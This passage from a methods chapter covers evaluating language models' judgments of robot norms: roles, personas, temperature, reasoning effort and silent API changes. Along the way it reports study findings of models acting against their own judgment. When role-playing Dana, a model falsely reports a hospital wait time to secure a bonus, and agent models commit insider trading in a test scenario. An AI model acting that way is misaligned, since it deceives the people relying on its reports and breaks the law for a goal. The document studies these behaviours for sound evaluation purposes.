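A role can also put the model inside the situation. Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 of their personas, asking some models to imagine being the narrator of the dispute or the narrator's opponent. These are the average ratings, where higher numbers put more blame on the opponent's side:

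| Point of view | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever person they were playing, and ratings from the two roles differed by about 1.5 points on a scale spanning four points. Reversing the order of the two actions had a smaller effect, changing GPT-4o's average by 0.13 points and LLaMA-4 Maverick's by 0.34. People might well show the same partiality, but Liu and colleagues had no human ratings from these roles. If the effect carries over to robots, a model will judge a robot that bumped into a visitor more leniently when the model is playing that robot.

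*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares what models judge right with what they choose to do. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average waiting time in the emergency room. The true average is 38 minutes, but reporting less than 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. One prompt described Dana's situation in the third person and asked which option was right, while the other began "You are Dana" and asked for an action. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when told it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

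Across all the scenarios that passed screening, this model acted against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than in versions without the pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed such a gap. Three models showed no detectable gap: Tulu 3, which starts from the same Llama weights but has different post-training; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; and GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning.

However, the prompts differed in more than point of view, because the model could reason before giving its judgment but had to choose its action with a single letter. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgments, so the lack of reasoning probably explains part of the gap. But reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards obeying a written rule, even in scenarios where this harmed an absent third party.

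In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models' answers about what they would do mostly matched their answers about what was right, but the prompts described a witness in the third person and offered no reward for staying silent. A delivery robot with a deadline is closer to Dana's position.

### "You are a robot"

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) gave four models robot roles in care, education and public services. In nine scenarios, the robot had to choose whom to help first, for example between three residents and one, a child and a grandparent, or a chief executive and a homeless patient. The prompts covered four country-language pairs, and the models made 57,600 choices.

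The robot's role and setting mattered, at least in combination with the people involved. In a rehabilitation clinic, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient over the chief executive in all 100 runs under 9 of the 16 combinations of country and prompt style. At a ticket counter, it rebooked a celebrity before an ordinary traveller in all 100 runs under 14 of the 16. The scenarios change the robot's job, the setting and the people at once, so these results can't isolate the effect of the role. The larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A. A preference for that letter could explain some of the unanimous choices, but not those for the homeless patient.

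Ng and Kasneci compared the models' ranking of the countries with the human ranking from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The two rankings barely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Only prompts that included examples of the local tendencies improved the match consistently, and those examples already contained part of the answer.

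The human data are about cars in fatal accidents, and the models chose whom to help rather than judging what is required, permitted or forbidden. Every prompt also gave the model the role of a robot. No one seems to have published an experiment that asks a model the same question about robot norms with and without such a role.

That experiment needs three versions for the corridor case. In the first, the system prompt is empty and the question is about "the robot". In the second, the system prompt tells the model it is a delivery robot, but the question is still about the robot in the vignette. In the third, the model is told it is that robot, and the question is about "you". Comparing the first two versions measures the effect of the robot role, and comparing the last two measures the effect of asking the model to judge its own action.

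### A panel of personas in place of a sample

Researchers can also give a model hundreds of personas and treat the answers as a simulated survey. The argument for this is that a survey average combines people who disagree, which a single role can't represent. A panel of personas costs little, and researchers can match its ages, countries and incomes to those of a real sample. Personas also shift answers in plausible directions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, older personas blamed the author more than younger ones did, and authoritarian-right personas more than libertarian-left ones. The team relates these differences to similar findings about people.

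But the panel of personas can still reflect the model's own bias. People's ratings of the 131 disputes averaged a neutral 3, while every persona group averaged below 3 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-4 Maverick. Increasing the share of older or conservative personas can't correct this, because any weighted average of numbers below 3 is also below 3. Qwen3-235B more often blamed the others, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

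The spread of answers is a separate problem. For people or personas sorted into groups $g$, with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the total variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_g) + \operatorname{E}(\sigma_g^2)$$

Among people, the second part of the variation is real disagreement between those who share a description. Two retired bus drivers from Brazil can have quite different views about robots. In a panel with one short description per group, this part is only the model's variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0.1 has almost none, so a hundred copies of the bus driver would nearly always agree. Raising the temperature adds variation, and at some setting the total might equal the human figure, but the increase would come from random token choices rather than different reasons or experiences.

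Costa and colleagues' susceptibility figures can't show whether the first part is realistic, because their personas don't represent any population and the study had no human answers for comparison. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The study asked 11 models, without giving them personas, how many people would agree with each of 400 everyday rules, and compared their estimates with those of 100 Americans. The models agreed with one another slightly more than the people did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was between 0.11 and 0.16 for the models, depending on the prompt, and −0.03 for the people. Nine of the models gave estimates closest to those of people aged 18 to 29. Using several models therefore doesn't guarantee a more diverse panel.

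A simulated panel can help find confusing questions before a survey. It isn't yet a substitute for asking people, because norms for robots are still unsettled. If 60 of 100 people oppose the corridor shortcut and 40 accept it, a panel in which every persona opposes it gets the majority right but misses the disagreement, which may be what the hospital most needs to know. Anyone who uses a panel should compare the whole distribution of answers to each item with human data, not just the averages.

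### Choosing and reporting a role

Researchers should choose the role to fit the claim they want to make. For a comparison with a survey, the participant role is reasonable, as long as the researcher also runs the items without a role and reports both agreement figures. Picking the role whose answers best match the human answers would be another way of tuning the prompt. An expert role suits a question about professional standards, but the researcher should check the answers against the actual standards. A demographic role makes sense only if there are answers from that group to compare against.

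Someone building a robot should test the complete system prompt the robot will use, including its name, personality and goals. It helps to ask the model both what the robot should do and what "you" will do, with the same answer format and opportunity to reason. If the two answers differ, the role or goals in the prompt may be leading the model to depart from its own judgment.

A published result should include the system prompt word for word, or a statement that there was none. It should also specify whether the role was assigned in the system prompt or the user's message, since moving instructions between the two can also reverse verdicts. For a panel of personas, readers also need to know where the personas came from, how many times each was run, and how much verdicts varied within and across personas.

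A commercial chat app or talking robot may have a system prompt that its users never see. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) prints the prompts for two robot characters, each about 800 words long. The prompt for one character, Alice, gives her the goal of learning when a robot may lie and has her open with a story about a friend who lied to protect someone. A visitor who asked Alice whether robots may lie would get an answer influenced by that story, and could easily mistake it for the answer the underlying model would give without the prompt.

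Researchers should query the model through an API, where they can set the system prompt themselves. If they want to study a chat product instead, they should name it, give the date and describe the model's role as unknown. Asking the model to reveal its instructions isn't a reliable check, since it may refuse or make them up. Running the same items on the product and through the API gives a rough idea of how much the hidden prompt affects the answers, although the sampling settings and the model version may differ too.

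## Temperature, reasoning settings and repeated runs

After writing the prompt, a researcher has to choose the sampling settings and how many times to ask each question. Many set the temperature to 0 and ask once. A single answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different verdict, and even at temperature 0 the answer may change between calls if the model runs on a provider's servers.

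### How temperature changes a verdict

Suppose a model answers two questions about the delivery robot with "yes" or "no". "May the robot drive between the visitors?" is a close question, and at temperature 1 the model says "yes" with probability 0.55. "May the robot wait for the visitors to move?" is clearer, with a probability of 0.90. When there are only two possible answers, temperature $T$ raises the odds of "yes" to the power $1/T$:

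$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

| Temperature | Close question: yes / no | Clear question: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

At temperature 0 the model answers "yes" to both questions every time, and the 55 to 45 split disappears.

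Temperature can't change which of two one-word answers is more common unless the model writes its reasons first. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model opens with the nurse's hurry in 40% of runs, and answers yes in 95% of those. In the other 60% it opens with the visitors' conversation, in one of two wordings with a probability of 30% each, and answers no in 95% of those. Overall, it answers no 59% of the time. At temperature 0 the model always produces the most probable opening, the nurse's hurry, and then answers yes, which is its minority verdict at temperature 1.

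### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a huge number of these additions for every token.

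Willison (2025) summarises an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes varying answers from most language models to changes in batch size, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic may split up a sum differently for different batch sizes, which can change the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a server can therefore be deterministic for a given batch and still return different results when a user sends the same prompt twice, because other people's requests have changed the batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since the seed controls only the draw from the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves.

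The numerical differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average standard deviation was about 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a number format that rounds coarsely, and below 0.001 in the finer FP16 format. A shift of 0.005 wouldn't change a one-word verdict with a 55 to 45 split.

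Such differences are more likely to change longer answers, because two candidate tokens may be almost equally likely at some point, and the text can continue differently from there. If one token in 1,000 diverged (an invented figure), a one-token verdict would almost never change, but 39% of 500-token answers would diverge somewhere. This may explain why published results differ so much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs diverged at only a few token positions across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between temperature-0 runs.

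Above temperature 0, small numerical differences also change the probability of sampling each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this effect negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where answers to contested norm questions fall.

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), server software for running models has begun to include routines whose results don't depend on the batch, although *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that this has a drawback. With these routines, a researcher who runs an open model can get exactly the same output every time.

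### Effort in place of temperature

With many recent models, researchers can't choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that changes the temperature from its default. The guide adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so researchers can only estimate the distribution of these models' verdicts by asking the same question repeatedly.

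The effort setting, with levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Neither provider's guide explains why it replaced temperature. One likely reason is that temperature affects every token of the reasoning. A single badly sampled token can lead to errors in the rest of a long argument, while always picking the most probable token can keep the model on a poor line of reasoning. Effort also gives customers control over speed and cost.

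Changing the reasoning effort changes which reasons go into the model's answer, so it can move the verdict in either direction and make repeated runs agree more or less. Low effort therefore doesn't make answers repeatable in the way that a low temperature roughly does. Since reasoning also changes some response-form biases, researchers should treat effort as a sampling choice, set it explicitly and test more than one level.

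Effort levels with the same name aren't comparable between models. At the same level, Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5. The default level also differs. It is "high" on Claude Opus 5 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Some software accepts a temperature and then ignores it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many providers, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 succeed if they include a temperature, but the value has no effect. Docker documents that its agent software drops the user's temperature when Claude's extended thinking is on. A researcher who varied the temperature through such software would find no effect and might conclude that temperature doesn't matter.

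### Forty-eight points between temperatures

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how temperature affects a moral choice. They used a published scenario in which a model working as an agent has the opportunity to engage in illegal insider trading. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each setting. These are the shares of runs in which six of the models broke the law:

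| Model | Violations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, rising to 53.3% at 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as the temperature rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% throughout |

DeepSeek's rate of insider trading rose by 48 percentage points between temperature 0 and temperature 0.6. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. Someone who tested this model only at temperature 0 would conclude that it almost never trades on inside information, although it did so about half the time at 0.6.

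GPT-5's flat line may not be evidence of how temperature affects its answers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 doesn't support the parameter. If the experiment's software dropped the value, GPT-5 ran at the same temperature for all eleven settings.

Temperature 0 didn't make the models deterministic, assuming the hosts applied the setting. A deterministic model would break the law in either none or all of the 300 runs, but DeepSeek broke it in 16 and Mistral in at most 76%.

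Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature. They report that "variability" between these repetitions was 3 to 10 percentage points and that lowering the temperature didn't reduce it. They don't define the word, and the finding depends on what it means. If a model breaks the law with probability $p$ in each run, the standard error of the rate over $n$ runs is

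$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 runs and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points. Among six such rates, the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.5 standard errors, or 7.3 points. At a rate of 5%, the average gap is 3.2 points. If "variability" means this gap, 3 to 10 points is about what sampling noise would produce, even if nothing on the servers changed between repetitions.

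If the reported 3 to 10 points are standard deviations, 3 points would still be ordinary noise, but 10 would be more than three times what chance predicts. Something else would have to differ between the repetitions, such as the hardware or the model version. The first reading seems more likely, because it accounts for the whole reported range. On either reading, the runs differed at temperature 0, so Libert and colleagues are right that this setting doesn't make an evaluation reproducible.

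### Why other studies find small effects

Several studies of moral judgment found that temperature or repeated sampling made little difference. In the experiment where models played teachers, for example, only some harmful behaviour depended much on temperature. But for the personality questionnaires, Jiang and colleagues asked each question ten times, kept only the most common answer, averaged these answers within each trait and rounded the result to the nearest half point. This scoring removes most of the variation that temperature adds. If a model answers 4 in 90% of runs at a low temperature and in 60% at a high one, the most common of ten answers will usually be 4 either way.

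*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models at a temperature of 0.5 and reports a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements. Most models therefore kept their overall leaning from run to run, but the result doesn't show how that leaning would change at another temperature. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the value preferences in ten long answers sampled at temperature 0.9. Rankings of values were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for questions about politics, crime or technology. A ranking that combines many questions can stay much the same while individual verdicts change.

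*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, a 2026 study of a model's internal activity, found similar averages over 17 prompts at six temperatures. But each prompt ran only once per temperature, and the paper cautions that this doesn't rule out an effect of temperature.

The choice of cases also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge each of 200 Reddit disputes 15 times at temperature 0.4. They measured the spread of verdicts by normalized entropy, which is 0 if all 15 verdicts are the same and 1 if the five possible verdicts are equally common. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen2.5-72B 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157.

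GPT-4.1's low average entropy of 0.043 can hide large instability on a few disputes. An even split between two verdicts has an entropy of only 0.43, so the model could average 0.043 if it gave the same verdict every time on 90% of the disputes and split evenly between two verdicts on the other 10%. DeepSeek's average could come from even splits on 36% of them. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but the instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases.

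The large and small effects are compatible because temperature can greatly change the verdict rate on one contested case while barely changing an average over many cases, most of which are clear. In a robot-norm survey, the rank correlation with human ratings could therefore be stable across temperatures even if the verdict on the corridor shortcut changes.

### How many runs are enough

The standard error also tells a researcher how many runs to make. For a question that the model answers with "yes" 70% of the time, the figures are:

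| Runs | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | too few for a useful range |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.026 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. Twenty runs are enough to separate clear cases from contested ones, but not to compare two contested ones. With 100 runs at each of two effort levels, the two rates have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

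Finding out which verdict is more common can take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate isn't 50%, a researcher needs about 50 runs if the rate is 70%, 190 if it is 60%, and 780 if it is 55%. For the close question about the corridor, a researcher would usually do better to stop at 100 runs and call the verdict contested.

Unanimous runs leave some doubt too. If the model forbids an action in all 20 runs, it could still permit the action up to 14% of the time (the 95% confidence limit). After 300 unanimous runs, that limit falls to about 1%.

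These calculations assume that the runs are independent. This is doubtful at temperature 0, because calls sent within a few seconds of each other when server load is light may run under the same conditions and return the same text. Ten identical answers would then provide little more information than one. Spreading the calls over several hours should help, as should using a temperature above 0 where the provider allows it.

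If the model answers with a single token, without reasoning first, and the API returns token probabilities, one call can replace most of these runs.

### Majority vote or distribution

Many studies run each question an odd number of times and keep the majority verdict. How often this returns the model's more common verdict depends on how common it is:

| Share of the more common verdict | 5 runs | 21 runs | 101 runs |
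|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 68% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |

If a model gives one verdict in 60% of runs, the majority of five runs is only modestly more likely to match that verdict than a single run is. Two research teams that each took the majority of five runs would reach the same verdict only 57% of the time, even with the same model, prompt and settings.

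More runs make the majority reliable, but they also make a weak leaning look firm. At 101 runs, a model that says yes 60% of the time gets a "yes" almost as dependably as one that says yes every time. A majority is adequate when the task needs a single label per case and nearly all the runs agree. Otherwise the researcher should keep the distribution, especially in three situations:

- **The human answers are divided.** A majority label can't show whether the model treats the question as similarly open. A split across runs isn't the same thing as disagreement between people, but it does at least mark the case as contested.
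- **The rare verdict is the dangerous one.** A majority vote would have scored DeepSeek's 5.3% of illegal trades at temperature 0 as perfect behaviour. A robot that pushes past a patient in one run out of twenty has a problem that no majority will reveal.
- **The answers are ratings.** Keeping only the most common score discards small but real differences between cases, which a rank correlation needs.

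The researcher should also count the runs for each prompt form separately before averaging them. In the main study by Libert and colleagues, which ran at temperature 0.7, an agent for a financial service had to decide whether to give a customer details of its data policy. Six of the nine models had average disclosure rates close enough to 50% that Libert and colleagues described them as giving opposite verdicts on the same prompt about half the time. But each average combines five paraphrases, so a model that always disclosed the details under some paraphrases and never under others could get the same average without ever changing its verdict on the same prompt. More runs would help with random variation but not with sensitivity to wording, and the researcher can tell the two apart only from the separate counts.

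## Changes to the model behind an API name

A researcher who repeats a query a few months later with the same prompt, persona and number of runs may get different verdicts because the provider has changed something behind the model name. Providers announce some of these changes, but users can discover the rest only from the model's answers.

### Snapshots, aliases and what surrounds them

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that the provider can point to a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names starting with the 4.6 generation.

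Hosting services and client programs can add another layer of names. In its 2024 page *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, Microsoft announced that customers' installations of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that were set to update automatically would move to a newer version that November. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has its own model aliases and effort settings, which are described in the company's *Model configuration*.

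The behaviour of a fixed model snapshot can still change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the model's learned numbers) under an existing name, but it does change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling software. It warns that these changes occasionally cause "minor differences". *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers in general as updating even the weights without changing the API address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possible changes, including new system prompts and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

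| Change | How a user can find out |
|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new snapshot | Provider's documentation |
| The provider retires a snapshot | Advance notice, then failed calls |
| A new version has a different default effort | Release notes |
| The safety filter becomes stricter | New refusals |
| A chat product gets a new system prompt | Often only from the answers |
| Router, sampling software or quantization changes | Usually only from the answers |
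| Client software sends different text | Capturing the requests it sends |

Using the snapshot's name and setting the effort explicitly protects against two of these changes. Counting failed calls doesn't reveal a silent update, because the model still returns valid answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring the distribution of outputs as well.

### From the 2023 comparison to hourly tracking

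*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and opinion-survey questions in June, a change that matters more for judgments of robot norms than the change in accuracy on primes.

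If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A new preference for one answer could therefore explain much of GPT-4's drop to 51%, even if the model didn't get worse at arithmetic. The study compared two versions that OpenAI had released separately, so it shows what can happen when an alias switches to a new version, but not whether a snapshot stays the same.

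*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes by repeatedly requesting a single token and checking whether its probabilities have shifted. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those monitored. When they asked two of the providers about the changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

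Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This shows that a host can change how it serves a model even though the published weights stay the same. Most of the monitored endpoints may have served open models, so the count doesn't show that hosts change open models more often than closed ones. The method costs an estimated $0.14 a year, but it needs token probabilities, which some of the newest models don't return.

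### Sonnet 4.6 in June and August

Huang, who separated the effects of answer words and option order, also documents a change under an unchanged snapshot name. He compared 768 matched trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart. Both sets used the same effort settings and command-line client, a program that sends typed requests to the model. The client added the same text both times, apart from dates and version numbers.

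| | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 |
| Runs at low effort with any reasoning | 59% | 0% |
| Order effect, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Yes/no contrast, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. At maximum effort in August, it wrote about 80% as much reasoning as in June, but it reasoned in every run, up from 59% of runs in June. Raising the effort therefore didn't restore the June conditions.

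The order effect, a bias towards the last option, roughly halved. That estimate rests on only 11 matched groups of trials, but two larger comparisons found similar reductions of 41% and 48%. Changes in reasoning can't explain the drop, because reasoning was turned off.

Huang concludes that one bias changed while another stayed the same, but the yes/no contrast may look stable only because two changes cancelled out. In his main design, the contrast is the sum of the word effect and the position effect. If that also holds for these measurements, which are related to the main ones but not identical, then the pull towards the word "no" strengthened by 0.085 as the position effect weakened by the same amount.

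Huang couldn't identify the cause and found no notice of the change. If the weights stayed fixed, as Anthropic says, something in the serving software must have changed, but an outsider can't check this. Either way, an order correction measured in June would have been about twice as large as it should have been in August.

Slow data collection creates a related problem. In Huang's main experiment, 13 of the 23 configurations took at least a week to run, and he collected the prompt forms one after another. A change in the model during that time could look like an effect of the prompt form. Huang recommends mixing the forms throughout the collection period. Researchers should also repeat some earlier queries before combining data from different dates.

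### What command-line clients add

A client can change the query even if the provider changes nothing. Huang intercepted the requests that three command-line clients sent. His prompt had 1,295 characters. By default, Anthropic's client added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, roughly 5,500 characters about the user's computer, and descriptions of 30 tools. OpenAI's Codex client added about 28,000 characters of instructions and 8 tools. A researcher who typed a robot-norm question into either client would be asking a model with a programming-assistant persona rather than one without a persona.

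With both clients set to add as little as possible, Anthropic's client still added about 500 characters, and Codex sent an instruction and four tool descriptions. A later release of Anthropic's client also changed its message numbering.

The client's effect on the answers depended on the model. Without reasoning, the share of answers in a usable format differed between the client and direct API calls by 41 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 but only 0.1 points for Sonnet 4.6. In most of these comparisons, Huang couldn't separate the client's effect from the date's because he collected the two sets of answers at different times. He could partly separate them for Sonnet 4.6, where time accounted for most of the apparent client effect on option order. The safest approach is to call the API directly and record every parameter.

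### Can the robot-norm snapshots still be called?

Wachowiak and colleagues named the exact versions they used in their reruns of human–robot studies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives these shutdown dates:

| Model in the study | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-vision-preview | 6 December 2024 |
| davinci-002 (the GPT-3 base model) | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |

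By mid-November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed gpt-4-0613 among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the October shutdown, scheduled for the same date as that of the alias "gpt-4", went ahead. If so, researchers can no longer query the model behind the 0.82 correlation through OpenAI's standard API, although OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Other hosts can have different shutdown dates. For example, Microsoft planned to keep the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 until January 2025, four months longer than OpenAI did.

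Newer studies will soon have the same problem. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Researchers should check a model's shutdown date through the API before starting a long study.

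### Snapshots, open weights and saved answers

| Remedy | What it makes possible later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | New questions to the same weights | Ends with retirement; the serving software can change |
| Own copy of open weights | New questions for as long as the copy runs | Needs hardware; excludes closed models |
| Saved raw outputs | New analyses of the old answers | No new questions |

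Wachowiak and colleagues used dated snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for the text experiments, ran the open LLaMA-2 models on their university's computers, and published their code, data and all model outputs. Anyone can still use those outputs to recalculate GPT-4's agreement with people using a different measure, or to look for the situations where it did worst. But nobody can tell from them whether reversing the answer scale would have changed GPT-4's ratings.

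Researchers should save the complete request, the date, the model name that the API returned, and every answer, including refusals and unusable replies. They should also save token probabilities if the API returns them. Cleaned-up scores alone aren't enough, because a later reader may disagree with how the researchers interpreted an answer.

Open weights let researchers rerun a study on the same model, but only if they keep a copy and record the prompt template, number format and software version. Using the model through a hosting company doesn't give this protection, as the suspected changes to hosted open models suggest. An open model may also be a poor substitute, since in the communication study LLaMA-2 70B's correlation with people was only about half of GPT-4's. A sensible compromise is to run the main study on the strongest suitable model and repeat it on an archived open one, so that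 later researchers can at least test whether the prompt effects recur.

### Monitoring with a fixed set of items

A researcher can watch for changes by asking the same questions at regular intervals. Suppose a set contains 200 robot-norm items, and repeated runs before the study show that 5% of the verdicts normally differ from those in a saved reference run. If items flip independently of one another, the expected number of flips and its standard deviation are

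$$np = 200 \times 0.05 = 10, \qquad \sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$$

Twenty-five flips in one check is almost five standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce 25 or more only about once in 40,000 checks, so something has almost certainly changed.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 20 flips would cause a false alarm in about 0.3% of checks, or a 13% chance of at least one in a year of weekly checks. If the flip rate doubled to 10%, each check would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change. A threshold of 17 would catch more changes but would probably cause at least one false alarm a year.

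This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that items flip independently. Suppose the 200 items are 20 vignettes with ten paraphrases each, and all the paraphrases of a vignette flip together. The expected number of flips is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 9.7, and 25 or more flips would occur by chance in about one check in thirteen. It is better to use 200 different situations, or to count each group of paraphrases as one item.

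The normal flip rate also has to come from the model being monitored. Huang sent identical prompts to three models again, days or weeks later, with reasoning off. His figures would imply these numbers for a set of 200 independent items:

| Model | Answers that differed | Expected flips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5% | 5 | 2.2 |
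| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.4% | 29 | 5.0 |

Twenty-five flips would be a clear warning for either Claude model but slightly fewer than expected for Luna. Huang's prompts were moral dilemmas run at temperature 1, so a set of robot-norm items needs its own baseline. Repeating 200 items once is not enough to estimate that baseline, because an observed flip rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate of 8%, and 25 flips would be much less surprising at 8%. Repeating them several times, on different days, gives a better estimate.

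A flip count can miss a change that matters. Sonnet 4.6's order effect weakened by 0.085, which corresponds to moving only about 4% of answers from one option to the other, or roughly 8 in 200. The researcher should also track the share of "yes" answers, the share choosing the first option, refusals, unusable replies and reasoning length. In Huang's case, the refusals and missing reasoning would have been much easier to spot than the weaker order effect.

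After an alarm, the researcher should repeat the check and rule out changes in their own software. If the change persists, they should analyze answers from before and after it separately, and they must remeasure any corrections for option order or wording.

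## Checking and reporting a published agreement figure

A reader can check a published agreement figure by looking up the verb, wording, option order, role, sampling settings and model version in the paper. Four published comparisons show how much such a check reveals, although only the first is about robots.

In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) asked people and six models whether a robot should lie while it sorts pills with an older adult, teaches a child to swim, or plays a game with either of them. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues gave five models 20 situations at home, such as a guest asking if there is a safe, and had people rate the replies. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked four models how appropriate Americans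 would find 37 behaviours in each of 15 settings (555 scenarios). In the fourth comparison, Galarnyk and colleagues had eleven models estimate how many people would agree with 400 everyday rules.

| | Robot deception | Home situations | Everyday norms | Everyday rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About robots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human data | 82 people, yes/no answers | Answers from 3 people; 222 raters | 555 people, ratings from 0 to 9 | 100 people, 50 per rule |
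| Result | GPT-4 matched the majority most often | GPT-4's replies scored 8.19 out of 10, people's 7.67 | GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, GPT-4.5 89% | The best model was 0.51 to 0.66 steps from people, depending on the prompt |
| Wording | Questions printed, one version | Full prompt, one version | Full prompt, one version | Full prompts, three versions |
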